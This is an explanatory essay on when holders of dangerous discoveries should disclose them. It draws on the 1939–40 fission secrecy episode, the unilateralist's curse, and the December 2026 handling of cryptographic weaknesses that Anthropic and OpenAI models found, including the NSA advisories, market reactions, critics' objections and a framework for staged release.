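| Holder's choice | Software that takes 2 months to fix | Equipment that takes 48 months to replace |
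|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 2 | 48 |
| Warn defenders privately | 0.1 | 30 |
| Tell nobody | 41 | 41 |

Publishing is far better than silence for the software and somewhat worse for the equipment. A private warning is best for both, though for the equipment it beats silence only if the chance of an immediate leak is below about 60%. It also requires knowing whom to warn. With a software flaw, that may be just the software's maker, but the defenders of a widely used code include nearly every bank, government and website.

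An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them after learning how to break the code. Changing the code next year would protect messages sent after the change, but not those already recorded. If a message has to stay secret for ten years and attackers will be able to break the current code in five, the sender needs the new code before sending it.

### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

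Physicists faced this decision when they learned that uranium atoms could split. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, saw that if each split released enough neutrons to cause more splits, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to raise the idea of withholding such results. The historian Spencer Weart tells the story in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976).

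Joliot-Curie's team published its discovery of the extra neutrons in *Nature* in March. Szilard's group and Enrico Fermi's had also found them, and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication. At the end of March, Szilard's colleague Victor Weisskopf cabled Europe to propose that physicists there join them in withholding results. British physicists were willing to help. The French replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported related work in February.

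In April the French team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number would make a chain reaction plausible. That month, German scientists alerted their government to the military possibilities of uranium.

Szilard's plan required every laboratory to withhold its results, even though each suspected that others would publish and take the credit. The French also had a fair point about the news report, because as more of a secret gets out, withholding the rest protects less, and those who withhold it still give up credit.

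The war changed the incentives, and in 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send sensitive papers to a committee before printing them. Authors could have their papers dated on arrival and published after the war, so they no longer lost priority by withholding them. Louis Turner's paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, which pointed towards plutonium, was withheld from May 1940 until 1946. The arrangement was incomplete at first. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of element 93, the step before plutonium, and the British protested.

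Fermi also reluctantly agreed to withhold his finding that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. German researchers measured higher neutron absorption in graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, which also had far less money than the American one.

Withholding research can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission by the field's leading researchers. He concluded that Western governments were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

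### One publisher is enough

Joliot-Curie's refusal illustrates what Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several people can each take an irreversible step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

Suppose five holders have the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so even if none of them is reckless, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten holders, that chance rises to 65%.

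If the five agreed to publish only when at least three of them thought it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 0.9%. But if all five had to approve, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe publication, there would be a 41% chance of withholding something useful. These figures assume that the holders err independently. Laboratories that rely on the same advisers will tend to make the same mistake, so a vote among them adds little.

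Publication norms can get holders to consult each other before one of them acts. After OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, began working on such norms. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. It asks researchers to describe the possible harms of their work, and research leaders to review those harms early and reward people who point them out. It also asks conferences to consider harms in peer review and to have a separate process for risky papers.

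Early review is the most useful of these for a scarce solution, because many people have already read a paper by the time it reaches a conference. Breit's committee worked because a few journals controlled publication, but an AI laboratory can post a paper on its own website. Only the laboratory's managers, its government or an agreement with other holders of the solution can prevent that.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

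Anthropic and OpenAI have handled their cryptographic discoveries in a way closer to Breit's system than to Szilard's. They said in their joint statement of 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so users have to replace the affected codes rather than repair them. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

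*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) recounts that rumours had been circulating for a while. Then on 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes Chen's warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

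On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, issued a joint warning with two other US cybersecurity offices. They confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and judged that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

In a separate notice, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's guidance was to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. The agency didn't say in it that anyone had broken those methods. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the faster move the same day, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind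 US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto).

The NSA's own notice sounded more alarming than the joint one. In it, the agency called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. They are compatible if the danger is serious but some way off, though a hurried reader could easily have come away with only one of the two messages.

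The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which gave some independent confirmation. Constantin reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

On 5 December the two companies confirmed that the warning referred to their work. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rest on different mathematics. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and exact discovery dates. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They had also brought forward their own systems' migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

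That is much faster than the government's existing timetable. An order that President Trump signed in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. NIST has since promised a faster schedule.

Anthropic made the opposite choice about another result. On 30 November it published research on an attack on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, after showing it to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, so Anthropic could publish the method at little risk, as both companies had done with their 3-SAT algorithms.

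### What the warning gave to defenders, rivals and markets

The best argument for the companies' approach is that it gave defenders a reason to hurry when a remedy was already available. A software patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, but switching to a post-quantum code reveals nothing about how to break the old one. Knowing the method of attack would not change what most users have to do.

But they didn't learn which codes were weaker, or by how much. This matters to anyone who can't switch soon, because the NSA's guidance suggests that large RSA keys might serve as a stopgap. RSA and elliptic curves are the two main families of codes that the new standards would replace. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed, and that he advised people to assume both families were affected. People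 who follow that advice can't rely on large RSA keys until they switch.

Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was "broken". Cryptographers call a curve broken if any attack on it is clearly faster than its designers allowed for. An attack on P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The next table shows how long some shorter attacks would take at a billion billion steps a second.

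| Steps needed | Time | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 trillion years | None |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years | Replace the code on a planned schedule |
| 2⁸⁰ | 14 days | Replace the code at once, starting with the most valuable keys |

A cryptographer could call P-256 broken in either of the last two cases. The official claim of no immediate threat suggests a case closer to the middle row, but attacks tend to improve. Publishing a rough estimate of P-256's remaining strength would have helped defenders set priorities without revealing how the attack works.

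Rivals learned that the solution exists, and some outsiders thought they could work out much more. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) studied which methods the NSA wanted operators to find and concluded within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum computing.

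Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, trusts Valsorda's judgement but draws a less confident conclusion from the same list. Earlier NSA guidance had already preferred larger curves and RSA keys, so the agency might have printed this list with or without a new attack. They disagree about how likely the list was without one. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that the NSA has a new attack, and assumes the agency would certainly print the list if it did. If the NSA had only a 20% chance of printing the list without an attack, seeing it raises the reader's estimate to 83%. If that chance was 90%, the estimate rises only to 53%.

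Withholding the name of a code delays rivals less once they are already guessing it. Suppose a rival would find the method at a rate of 0.3 a month if all its researchers worked on the right kind of code. If it divides them evenly among three kinds, the average wait is ten months, and naming the right kind cuts this to 3.3 months by letting the rival move everyone to it. But if the rival has already guessed well enough to put 80% of its researchers on the right kind, the average wait is 4.2 months, and naming the code saves it less than a month.

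Markets reacted to the guesses. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that its price fell to a two-year low after the warning. On 5 December it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had not said whether Bitcoin's curve was affected, so traders had little information to act on.

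The owners of four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer addresses. The coins were worth almost $9 million in total, and moving them may have been a sensible precaution. But the episode also gave everyone who knew the real answer a chance to profit, so a holder planning such an announcement should bar informed staff from trading.

### What the critics object to

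The security researcher Christopher Soghoian, one of the strongest critics of the secrecy, complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the public was left with hints while the experts who understood the findings were, as far as he knows, sworn to silence. NIST, which sets civilian standards, published one short statement that named no algorithm. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed migration, as large as the year-2000 computer repairs but without the years of planning and testing, and that important systems will fail in the process.

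Other experts were calmer. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the migration a strategic priority, not an emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should move quickly anyway. This is good advice, though the warning could have prevented some of the confusion by including it.

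Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST speak for it publicly. This seems right. The NSA has a use for broken codes, so foreign governments and many companies will doubt its reassurances even when they are true.

The more serious dispute is about the research itself. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Its two anonymous sources said the agency had also proposed security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. Two days later, the NSA disputed accounts of this kind and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). However, OpenAI's Sam Altman said publicly that the government was right to make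 decisions about code-breaking research.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery, because adversaries can make the same discoveries. Shafi Goldwasser is a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their joint statement. Citing it seems inconsistent with a pause, if they did agree to one.

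One of the Reuters sources put the loss at nearly two months of work at Anthropic, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates don't measure skill at cryptanalysis. Still, if they are roughly right, a two-month pause uses up most of the time that defenders were supposed to gain. The pause would be justified if the companies' security was too weak to stop thieves from stealing new attacks, but then it should end once the companies have fixed their security.

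A first look would also change who holds the methods. Other states would have to assume that the NSA was using each new method before anyone had replaced the code. The companies' restraint could not then reassure a rival state, even if they kept every promise. The government could reduce this suspicion by letting NIST receive the findings at the same time and setting a deadline for telling defenders.

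### What a holder can release

A holder can decide separately whether to publish each of five things. They are ordered roughly from safest to most dangerous, though fixes can sometimes come first.

1. Existence. The holder should tell the people who can organise a defence first, and the public once there is something useful for it to do. If no defence exists and nobody else seems close, an announcement mostly encourages rivals to search. If a comparable laboratory is probably close, waiting gains little.

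2. Affected systems. Names help defenders decide what to replace first and which stopgaps are safe. The holder should give them, with a rough estimate of the remaining strength, if outsiders are likely to guess them anyway. It can reasonably wait if the name would point rivals to a target they had overlooked.

3. Fixes. A fix that doesn't reveal the weakness, such as a new encryption standard, can go out immediately, even before the holder announces why it matters. A software patch gives attackers a clue, so the maker should have it ready to install automatically on the day of release.

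4. Evidence. Independent reviewers should see it early, under conditions of secrecy, because defenders will spend a great deal of money on the strength of the claim. For the public, the holder could solve a code-breaking challenge that outsiders have set. In some cases it could use a zero-knowledge proof, a technique Goldwasser helped invent, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why.

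5. Method. A result with no practical use can be published at once so that others can check it and build on it. A practical attack should stay private until the most important users have changed their codes, or until attackers plainly have it. Even then, messages recorded under the old code may still need protection.
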